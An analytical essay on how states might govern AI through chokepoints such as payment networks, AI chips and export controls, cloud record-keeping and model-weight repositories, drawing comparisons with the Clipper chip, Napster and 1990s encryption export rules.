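On 28 November 2010 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, began releasing American diplomatic cables. Within about ten days PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling donations to it. No court had ordered them to, and nobody had charged WikiLeaks with a crime over the cables. PayPal cited a State Department letter that described the site's activities as illegal. In January 2011 the US Treasury said it lacked the evidence to put WikiLeaks on its sanctions list, but the companies still refused to handle the donations. In October WikiLeaks said the payment blockade had destroyed 95 percent of its revenue, and it suspended publication to raise money.

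An Icelandic court ruled in 2012 that Valitor, Visa's local partner, had broken its contract by refusing the donations, and ordered it to resume processing them. Iceland's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2013. By then the blockade had lasted more than two years, and the US government had never had to justify it in court.

Payment companies, like most private businesses, may refuse customers. A refusal by Visa and Mastercard matters more, because a seller who loses both has no comparable network to turn to. This lack of an alternative makes card networks a good chokepoint, but it also makes their mistakes hard to escape. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* objects that the card companies pushed for the removal of games from the online stores Steam and Itch.io, as well as the removal of AI models that people had used to cause harm.

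Payment companies have also applied their rules unevenly. 404 Media reported that Stripe, a large processor, served Civitai and another AI image site while Stripe's published policy forbade adult content. Researchers later found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. In January 2026, after that finding, xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported. This connected payment companies directly to every remaining user of the tool, but a service owned by the world's richest man is much harder to drop than a small site. The Verge's *Payment processors were against CSAM until Grok started making it* contrasted their response with their record of acting aggressively against sexual images of children.

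American courts limit what officials may ask of payment companies. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that an Illinois sheriff had violated the right to free speech by threatening Visa and Mastercard to make them abandon Backpage, a site that carried advertisements for sex. Both companies had left within days. The attorneys general have a stronger legal position when they target fake intimate images, since publishing these without consent became a federal crime in 2025. Still, the South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025) warned the companies of "potential legal consequences" if they did not act, and a seller the companies dropped as a result would have no ruling to appeal.

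The gambling law was clumsy, but Congress passed it openly and tied it to bets that were already illegal. Regulators can also take processors to court. PYMNTS's *Nuvei Case Turns Chargebacks Into an FTC Warning Sign* (2026) describes two Federal Trade Commission cases that increase the risk for processors that know too little about the sellers they approve. A law like the gambling one could specify which AI services payment companies must refuse and give sellers a way to appeal, which Civitai did not have when its processor left.

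## Hardware: from the Clipper chip to AI chips

A card network cannot stop someone who already owns the machine they need, so a state might try to control the machine instead. This was seldom useful for regulating the internet. In the 1990s people could publish a website, copy a song or encrypt a message on the same ordinary personal computer they used for letters and household accounts, so restricting such machines would have restricted nearly everything people did with them.

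Equipment inside the network was easier to govern because it belonged to companies. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which made American telephone carriers build networks that police with legal authority could tap. The carriers argued for years about the cost, but they complied, and callers couldn't opt out because they didn't choose the telephone exchange's switches. The arrangement also created a security risk. American officials said in 2024 that hackers linked to China had broken into several carriers, and the hackers reportedly reached the wiretap systems.

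### The Clipper chip

The government also tried to build police access into telephones. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt calls while leaving the police a way to listen. AT&T had been about to sell a telephone scrambler with a different cipher, but agreed to use Clipper instead.

Each chip had a serial number and its own secret key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts and gave one to each of two agencies, so that neither could use the key alone. At the start of a call, the two telephones set up a temporary key for that conversation. The chip then sent a 128-bit block containing the temporary key (encrypted with the chip's own key), the serial number and a 16-bit checksum. Police with a court order could record the call, read the serial number, collect both parts of the chip's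 key and use them to recover the temporary key. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the checksum was valid.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the encryption without giving the police access. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a block of random numbers passes the test about once in 65,536 tries. Each try took Blaze's equipment 38 milliseconds, so finding a block that worked took about 42 minutes on average. The call would then use the government's strong cipher, but the police would find nonsense where the temporary key should have been. Few callers would wait that long, but several machines working together could shorten the search, and the delay would hardly matter for email.

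This flaw embarrassed the project, but Clipper probably failed for other reasons. The government could buy Clipper telephones for its own offices and make rival products hard to export, but the standard was voluntary for the public. In a Time/CNN poll of March 1994, 80 percent of Americans opposed it. Foreign customers had no reason to want a telephone that the US government could tap, and anyone with something to hide could run free encryption software on a personal computer. By 1996 the administration had abandoned the chip for other schemes.

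One company, Mykotronx, supplied all the chips, so Clipper would have scored 10,000, the maximum, on an index of market concentration. This concentration gave the government no control over encryption because people could easily do without the chips. Clipper was voluntary, so it is a weak test of what compulsion could have achieved. But a compulsory scheme would also have had to cover software on ordinary computers, which would have brought back the original difficulty.

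### Four properties of computing power

Nobody can train a leading AI model on an ordinary computer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute is a better target for regulation than the other inputs to AI, and gives four reasons.

Computing power is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a building that can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and need special arrangements for power. It is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count the chips and look up their speed. Its supply is also concentrated, as Akimitsu's index showed. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and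 the American company Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips when the paper came out.

The paper rates the other ingredients, and the finished model, by the same four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
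| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements, and the last column will change as companies enter or leave the market. The difference between compute and algorithms is more durable, because two people can't use the same chip capacity at once, while any number of people can use a published method.

Production of the Clipper chip was concentrated, but people didn't need the chip to encrypt their communications. A state that controls AI chips controls something that developers of leading models can't easily replace, at least for now.

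### How many chips a training run takes

The number of chips follows from a short calculation. If training takes *C* operations, each chip can do *s* operations a second, the developer keeps the chips busy for a fraction *u* of their theoretical speed, and the run lasts *t* seconds, then the number of chips is

*n* = *C* / (*s* × *u* × *t*)

A 2023 American executive order required developers to report to the government when a training run reached 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, each chip completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days (7,776,000 seconds). Finishing a run of 10²⁶ operations in that time would therefore take about 32,000 chips, which would fill 4,000 of the usual eight-chip servers.

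Koonin claims that training leaves inspectors nothing to look for, citing a model with 70 billion parameters (another word for weights) trained on rented machines. The same formula shows how large that job is. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens to train a model of this size in 2024, which comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 2,000 chips running for 90 days. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the bill is nearly $9 million. A developer could spend far less by using less text, but the model would be weaker. Either way, the bill would exceed an ordinary credit card limit, and the company renting out 2,000 chips for three months would know that it had a large customer.

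Koonin's argument about what a satellite can see is stronger. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* concedes that a builder could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding one doesn't reveal which computations it performs. But there were few to watch, since the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the class typically used for the largest models existed in 2023. Inspectors can use the outside of a building to decide where to ask questions, but they need the operator to answer most of them.

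Heim and colleagues found that cloud companies already have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. They thought these would probably let a company tell a large training run from other work, and measure how much compute it used, without reading the customer's code or data. A large training run can keep thousands of chips exchanging results at a steady rate for weeks, while a service's traffic rises and falls with its users' waking hours. A customer could try to disguise this pattern, and they listed making detection resistant to such tricks as an unsolved problem.

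So Koonin's claim holds for a bystander but is mostly wrong when the operator cooperates. He may well be right about a secret government project in the government's own buildings, because the operator would have something to hide.

### How quickly the number falls

The figure of 32,000 chips will soon be out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the compute needed falls to a third of its previous level each year, a run with the same result will need about 1,200 chips after three years and 44 after six, few enough to fit in six servers. These numbers assume that the chips themselves don't improve.

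The threefold rate comes from past research. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction a year. The estimate ranged from five to 14 months, or roughly 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

A newer estimate finds slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using combinations of published designs and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the compute needed for the same performance 12-fold, and better designs had cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

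That figure may be too low for large models. Patel and Han's biggest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than the example above. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements do little in small runs but more as runs grow. Davidson gives the invented example of a technique that saves a tenth of the computation at small scale but makes a large run four times as efficient. Patel and Han also had to rely on public methods and data, while leading companies keep many of theirs secret.

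The table shows how much the rate matters. Its last column gives the time until today's 32,000-chip run could be repeated on fewer than 1,000 chips, assuming inspectors can reliably find any run on 1,000 or more.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips after 3 years | Chips after 6 years | Years until under 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han's small runs) | 4,800 | 720 | 5.5 |
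| 3-fold | 1,200 | 44 | 3.2 |
| 10-fold (invented, for comparison) | 32 | Less than one | 1.5 |

Data from 2026 suggest that progress has sped up, though they don't show how much these numbers should change. The "loss" from pretraining, the first stage of training, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

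Multiplying the threefold rate by seven would be a mistake, because loss can fall through better methods or more chips, and a graph of loss against time doesn't show how much each contributed. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) gave an ordinary explanation for the jump, which was that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing power it hadn't been able to use. Such a catch-up would happen only once. OpenAI also tested its models on a small sample of text from its own code.

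Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. He attributes nearly all of that progress to later training and to models that reason before they answer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response from Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. The threefold rate may therefore be too cautious for 2026, but METR's analysis gives no alternative figure.

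Any of these rates is a problem for a law that names a fixed number of operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and the American reporting threshold of 10²⁶, which disappeared when President Trump revoked the executive order. If the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ today will take fewer than 10²⁵ in just over two years. Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they can monitor their models well enough. Such limits would keep more of their meaning as methods improve, but outsiders would need the developer's help to measure loss, whereas they can count chips without it.

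The computing power needed to match today's best models is falling, but the leading companies have used the efficiency gains to build better models, so their own training runs remain enormous. A state that can detect large runs therefore has some leverage over the newest models, and some years to prepare before much smaller groups can match them.

### Export controls and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the long-term aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the compute they need for frontier models, and says policy has moved toward it "in fits and starts".

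The restrictions concerned where a chip went, so a Chinese company could still rent chips that stayed in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", according to the Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS (2026).

A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The chip in the example above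 does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 16,000, so the limit is about 750 such chips.

With 750 chips, a customer would need more than ten years to complete the run of 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is strict by today's standards. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the same customer could get the same result in under five months by late 2029. The Commerce Department would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more businesses with no interest in frontier AI.

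The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the sale. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Data centres and exporters must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on who ultimately owns them (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). This requirement resembles the one for banks, and it makes foreign data centres enforce an American policy. They have reason to cooperate as long as they want more American chips.

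The same rule repealed an export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. American policy has thus moved toward controlling chips and away from a standing control on model weights, although in June the Commerce Department had used its export powers to shut down two of Anthropic's hosted models.

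A forecast attributed to the Chinese developer Moonshot gives an early indication of what the rule might do. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost access to such chips entirely. The company may have reasons to overstate or understate the damage, but if the forecast is right, losing the chips would greatly slow its releases without stopping them. That would help a government that wanted to keep a lead of some months, but not one that wanted to prevent Chinese frontier models altogether.

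Some chips reach China despite the controls. The new rule requires licences for five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) because the commerce secretary judged that buyers there posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on. Sales to American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the seller reports them. CyberScoop also mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have gone to China. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November after he resigned earlier that month, NPR reported. He told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips, according to PBS News. He said Nvidia had complied with the controls.

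Smuggling weakens the controls but does not make them pointless. A smuggled chip serves one buyer at a time, and a developer who wanted 32,000 of them would have to move thousands of heavy servers, pay a premium and do without the manufacturer's support.

### Cloud companies as record keepers

Heim and colleagues wanted cloud companies to help enforce AI rules, much as airlines help enforce aviation security. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to carry some people. A cloud company could likewise record how much compute each customer used, confirm the identity of large customers, and cut off any customer who broke the rules. It would also protect model weights on its machines from theft.

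The 2023 executive order had begun to set this up. It called for American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a highly capable model. In 2024, Heim and colleagues argued that the government should extend the scheme to domestic customers at the frontier. The order was revoked the next January, which left the American part of the plan without its legal basis. The November 2026 rule brings back customer checks only to keep chips from Chinese companies, and doesn't create a general register of who is training which models.

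Some of the largest developers own their data centres, so they would be keeping records on themselves. Heim and colleagues would apply the duties to compute that a company supplies to itself, but a regulator would then need its own way of checking the records. Without access to a customer's code and data, a cloud company also can't tell what text the customer trained a model on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

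Customers have a legitimate interest in keeping their work private, and a cloud company that monitors for dangerous training can monitor for other things. The intrusion is limited while the checks cover only a few customers spending tens of millions of dollars. Ansari notes that the intrusion grows if governments extend monitoring from training to everyday use, because each request may reveal something about the person who made it. If the threshold falls because training requires less compute, more small customers will be monitored too.

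### Checks built into chips

Some researchers want to use the chips to help with enforcement. The simplest proposal is to verify roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, using its secret key, and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

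Mapping services use similar timing to guess where internet users are, and people defeat them with a VPN. A VPN would not defeat the chip check, because relaying the reply slows it down and makes the chip look further away. A smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key, which is difficult but perhaps possible for a well-funded government. In May 2025 American legislators introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips.

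A more ambitious proposal would check what chips compute. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, suggested that chips occasionally record a trace of the weights they are working on, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of its training. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors pick 300 at random, they have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching the company, provided that it has declared all its chips and can't tamper with the records.

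Nvidia opposes such features. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building kill switches and backdoors into chips would be a gift to hackers, and cited the Clipper chip as the precedent. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

The comparison with Clipper is partly fair. Blaze defeated a scheme designed by the country's best codemakers by exploiting its short checksum, and a similar mistake in AI chips could remain in data centres for years. A feature that Washington controls also gives foreign buyers a reason to buy elsewhere, as it did in 1993. But Clipper exposed the content of private calls, while a location check reveals only where a piece of industrial equipment is. Buyers of Clipper telephones could also switch to free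 software, whereas buyers of AI chips have no such substitute. The proposal's prospects depend heavily on how long that remains true.

### Distillation

A developer short of chips can save computing by distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. A model learns much more from those answers than from ordinary text, especially if they include the reasoning steps.

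In its 2025 paper on R1, a reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of improving the same 32-billion-parameter model. Large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems and learned from its successes, brought it to 47 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems. Training it on examples generated by R1 brought it to 72.6 percent and took much less computing. DeepSeek was copying from its own model, with full access to the reasoning. An outsider copying a rival's hosted model usually sees less and may have to hide what it is doing.

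In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. People disagree about how much distillation has helped the companies. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted an American official who considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

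Distillation weakens chip controls but still leaves a state something to regulate, because training the student model requires chips, though fewer of them, and a teacher model. DeepSeek itself concluded that going beyond the existing limits of AI might still require more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning. The provider of a hosted teacher model can look for accounts that send millions of systematic questions and close them, though resold access makes it hard to know who the customer is. This doesn't work for open-weight teacher models, which can be used without an account.

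### Many sites and Chinese chips

Training used to require chips close together, because they had to exchange results after every small adjustment of the weights. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group of machines trains separately for several hundred steps before sharing its results with the others. In their tests on small models, eight groups did as well as closely connected machines while communicating 500 times less. The next year the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, with machines on three continents.

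By the six-operations rule, Prime Intellect's run took 6 × 10²² operations, about 1/1,700 of the 10²⁶ in the example. Spreading a frontier run so widely would be much harder. Someone who managed it could split 32,000 chips among 43 sites of about 750 each, and none of the sites would stand out in satellite images. But a seller could still count the chips before they left the factory. The November 2026 rule also adds together "linked data centers" that share work over a network. Dispersal therefore mainly defeats inspectors who look for large buildings, and is much less effective against those who track sales.

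China's own chips are a more serious limit on American control, because no American rule determines who may use them. Huawei designs AI chips called Ascend, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them without ASML's most advanced machines, which ASML has never been able to sell to China. Older machines can do the work, but less efficiently. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared a Huawei system of 384 chips with Nvidia's leading system of 72. Huawei's system did about 1.7 times as much computing in total but used 2.3 times as much electricity for each operation. A country with plenty of electricity can tolerate the extra use if it can make enough chips.

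Export controls have presumably sped up the growth of China's chip industry, since they guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers who can't buy better chips. They have also kept Chinese developers from getting the best hardware for years. Which effect matters more depends on how soon China can produce chips in large numbers, and people who want tighter controls tend to give different dates from those who want looser ones.

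AI hardware would remain governable even if China built a successful chip industry. Chinese data centres would be as big as American ones and use as much electricity, and the Chinese government could count the chips, license their use and cut off a developer whenever it liked. The United States would lose its leverage over Chinese developers, and an international limit on training would need both governments to take part.

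### Running a finished model

Hardware offers much less control once training is over. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a 1,000-token answer from a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. Training that model took as much computing as 45 billion such answers. If the user stores each weight in four bits, a common way to save space, the model takes 35 gigabytes and fits on a single data-centre chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* accepts that finding every computer that runs a given model would be extremely difficult, and says that regulating every use is neither feasible nor desirable. Its proposals concern the large data centres where companies train models and serve them to the public.

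Thresholds based on training also miss abilities that a model gains later. Ansari describes how a developer can improve a model without further training by having it attempt a problem many times, reason at greater length or work with other software. In his illustration, a capability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that does more computing for each answer. That would cut the 32,000 chips to about 320. None of the thresholds he reviews includes computing done after training.

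He examined 20 ways of governing models while they run, such as checking who sends requests or confirming which model is answering. Companies already sell or use the underlying technology for 15 of these methods, but he rated none of the 20 adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

Using more computation for each answer also brings back some of the demand for chips. A company that served millions of people this way would need a large data centre, which a state could find. But a few people with a single problem could run the model on a rented server for a week if they had its weights.

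## Files that anyone can copy: songs, encryption code and model weights

Model weights are files, and people were trying to stop others from copying files long before anyone published a language model. From 1999 the record industry fought people who shared songs over the internet. Through most of the 1990s the US government tried to keep strong encryption software from leaving the country. Copying continued in both cases. The record companies eventually recovered, while the government gave up most of its rules.

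### Napster and its successors

In June 1999 a student named Shawn Fanning released Napster, which let people copy songs from one another's computers. The songs never passed through the company's machines, but its servers kept the index that users needed to find them. Record companies sued that December. In early 2001, when Napster had more than 26 million users, a federal appeals court held that the company was probably liable because it knew about the copying and could block it.

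Napster then built a filter that it said caught 99.4 percent of the songs the companies had identified. The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, said this was not good enough and told Napster to get infringement down to zero. Napster's free service went offline in July 2001 and never came back.

Users moved to programs such as Kazaa, Grokster and Morpheus, which had no central index. Searches went from one user's computer to another, so the makers couldn't see or stop what people copied. For that reason, two lower courts held that Grokster and the maker of Morpheus were not liable. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Its ruling rested on the companies' intent and had little to do with how the programs worked. Both companies had promoted their software for infringement, partly by trying to attract former Napster users, and the Court held that anyone who distributes a product with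 that aim is liable for the infringement that follows. Grokster closed within months of the ruling.

A court order against LimeWire, the most popular remaining file-sharing program, followed in October 2010. The research firm NPD found that the share of American internet users who got music from such programs fell from 16 percent in late 2007 to 9 percent in late 2010.

### Lawsuits, blocked sites and cheap music

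The record companies also sued users. They began with 261 people in September 2003 and had sued about 35,000 by the end of 2008. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, who refused to settle, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs. If 20 million Americans were sharing files, the companies sued fewer than one in 500 of them.

The Pew Research Center found that the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29 percent in spring 2003 to 14 percent that winter, then rose to 18 percent by February 2004. Some of the fall was probably dishonesty, since the lawsuits gave people a reason not to admit to downloading. The economist Sudip Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided that problem by tracking what more than 2,000 people shared. Many cut back after the legal threats, especially those who had shared the most, but plenty of music remained available,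 since a listener needs only one other person to be offering a song.

Blocking websites had a similar weakness until courts ordered many sites blocked at once. Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and Rahul Telang found that when British internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, its users mostly went to other pirate sites. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014 reduced piracy and raised affected users' visits to paid legal services by 7 to 12 percent.

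By then it was easy to buy music legally. Apple began selling songs for 99 cents in 2003, and Spotify launched its streaming service in 2008. According to the American record industry's figures, its revenue fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to $6.7 billion in 2014, then rose to $17.7 billion in 2024. Adjusted for inflation, revenue in 2024 was still about a third lower than in 1999.

Revenue kept falling through five years of lawsuits against users and recovered only with streaming, so convenience probably did more than fear of being sued to bring back paying customers. Still, the legal services might have struggled if Napster had stayed open and free. Licensing made legal music easy to get, and the cases against companies kept piracy awkward by comparison. In a 2023 survey by the global industry body IFPI, 29 percent of people said they still got music in unlicensed ways. But copyright exists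 to keep people making music, and the industry contained copying well enough for that purpose. The economist Joel Waldfogel found no decline in the quality of new recordings after Napster.

### Encryption as a weapon

Until 1996 American export law listed strong encryption software alongside weapons. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave friends a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). It let ordinary people encrypt email so well that no government was known to be able to read it. Somebody posted it to Usenet, and copies soon reached other countries. The Customs Service began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 for exporting a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why.

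The export rules didn't cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages of a newer version and turned them into a working program.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued over the rules in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. Judge Patel, who later heard the Napster case, ruled that source code was speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and allowed no court review. The appeals court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but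 the government loosened its rules first and the rehearing never took place.

The new rules, issued in January 2000, allowed companies to export most encryption products of any strength after a single technical review. People could post source code online if they emailed the government to say where it was. By then there was little left to protect, since a George Washington University survey in 1999 had counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries.

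The controls had affected law-abiding companies most. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold foreign customers a version with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days using about 120 ordinary workstations. So for much of the decade a shopper in Paris had weak encryption, while the spies and drug traffickers whose messages the US government mainly wanted to read could download PGP. The weak keys also outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted them, which let attackers break connections that should have been secure.

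### What weights have in common with each

Most people want models, like songs, for ordinary reasons, and can already get them from a convenient legal service. Running a large model at home is far more trouble than opening a hosted one. Licensed music services drew listeners away from piracy because they sold the same songs. For somebody planning a cyberattack, though, weights are more like PGP, because a hosted model's provider tries to refuse the help that person wants.

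The largest models are also much harder to copy than songs or encryption code. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from October 2026, as a 3-trillion-parameter-class model. At four bits per weight, 3 trillion weights take up 1.5 terabytes, and downloading them over a home connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 33 hours. In 1999, a four-megabyte song took about ten minutes to download over a telephone modem. Just holding the weights in memory would take 19 of the 80-gigabyte data-centre chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

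Three rented eight-chip servers would be enough. At $2 an hour per chip, they would cost about $8,000 a week. A criminal gang could afford that, but it would have to rent the servers from somebody. Smaller models don't have this protection, and a large model's weights will still work when hardware is cheaper.

### Italy and DeepSeek

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing the data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's weights from Hugging Face. The same week, Microsoft began offering the model from its own data centres.

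The Italian order was about personal data. Someone who runs DeepSeek's weights on a computer in Milan sends nothing to China, so the downloads did little to defeat the order's purpose. But CEPS uses the case to show how little Europe can do about a downloadable file, and notes that investigations in 13 jurisdictions ran into similar difficulties. The case would be a failure of control if the authority had been worried about what the model could do, because the weights would then have been just as dangerous in Milan as on the company's servers.

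### The decision to publish

A developer may hold the only copies of a model's weights until it publishes them. Sharing them selectively is risky. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on 4chan as a torrent, which lets users share files directly with each other. A state that wants to keep a model from spreading has to make sure that the developer doesn't publish the weights or let them be leaked or stolen.

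Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so much of this power belongs to Beijing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that the Chinese government "certainly has the ability" to stop its companies from releasing weights. He concludes that officials didn't consider the risks of the models released so far unacceptable. Open releases have brought Chinese companies attention, investors and customers, and they let a company short of chips reach users it couldn't serve from its own data centres. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead officials to stop the releases, because anyone who used a model to organise would still have to communicate over closely watched platforms. He thinks a cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model, or a demonstration that one could help make a pathogen, is more likely to change officials' minds. Officials may also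 expect American companies, which are about six months ahead, to encounter new dangers first.

China has since begun to write rules for releases. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export freely, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that a social media account linked to state television explained the thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities among the world's top ten. The draft would ban exports of models trained on what China calls "core data". The account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and could keep releasing models abroad.

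The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of the American order that shut down Fable 5 in June. It leaves foreigners free to use a Chinese model through an app or website and covers only transfers of the technology itself. It also offers automatic licences for open-source releases, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). If the final rules keep that provision, they will resemble America's encryption rules of 2000, which let people publish what they liked as long as they told the government. The difference is that China could later stop granting the licences. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing "isn't shutting off the outflow now, but is making clear that it can".

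The United States has chosen not to use this power. The Biden administration's short-lived export rule on weights covered only closed models, as Just Security noted. The Trump administration's voluntary testing scheme states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). An American limit on publication would bind only American developers, who have not recently made the most capable open models.

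### Repositories and hosts

Most people download published weights from a few websites. CEPS wants the EU to put legal duties on Hugging Face and GitHub, a site for sharing code, because they are "the chokepoint the file actually passes through". Hugging Face is an American company with a large office in Paris, so both the United States and the EU can enforce laws against it. It can automatically detect exact copies of a banned file, but it may miss altered versions.

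Hugging Face is easier to replace than a card network. CEPS itself says that files spread through mirror sites and torrents, and Alibaba runs a large repository in China called ModelScope. The Pirate Bay study suggests that a rule covering one repository would mostly send users to another. A rule covering all the major repositories would do more, and would presumably deter people who follow a link out of curiosity, but it would make little difference to someone prepared to spend 33 hours downloading from a torrent.

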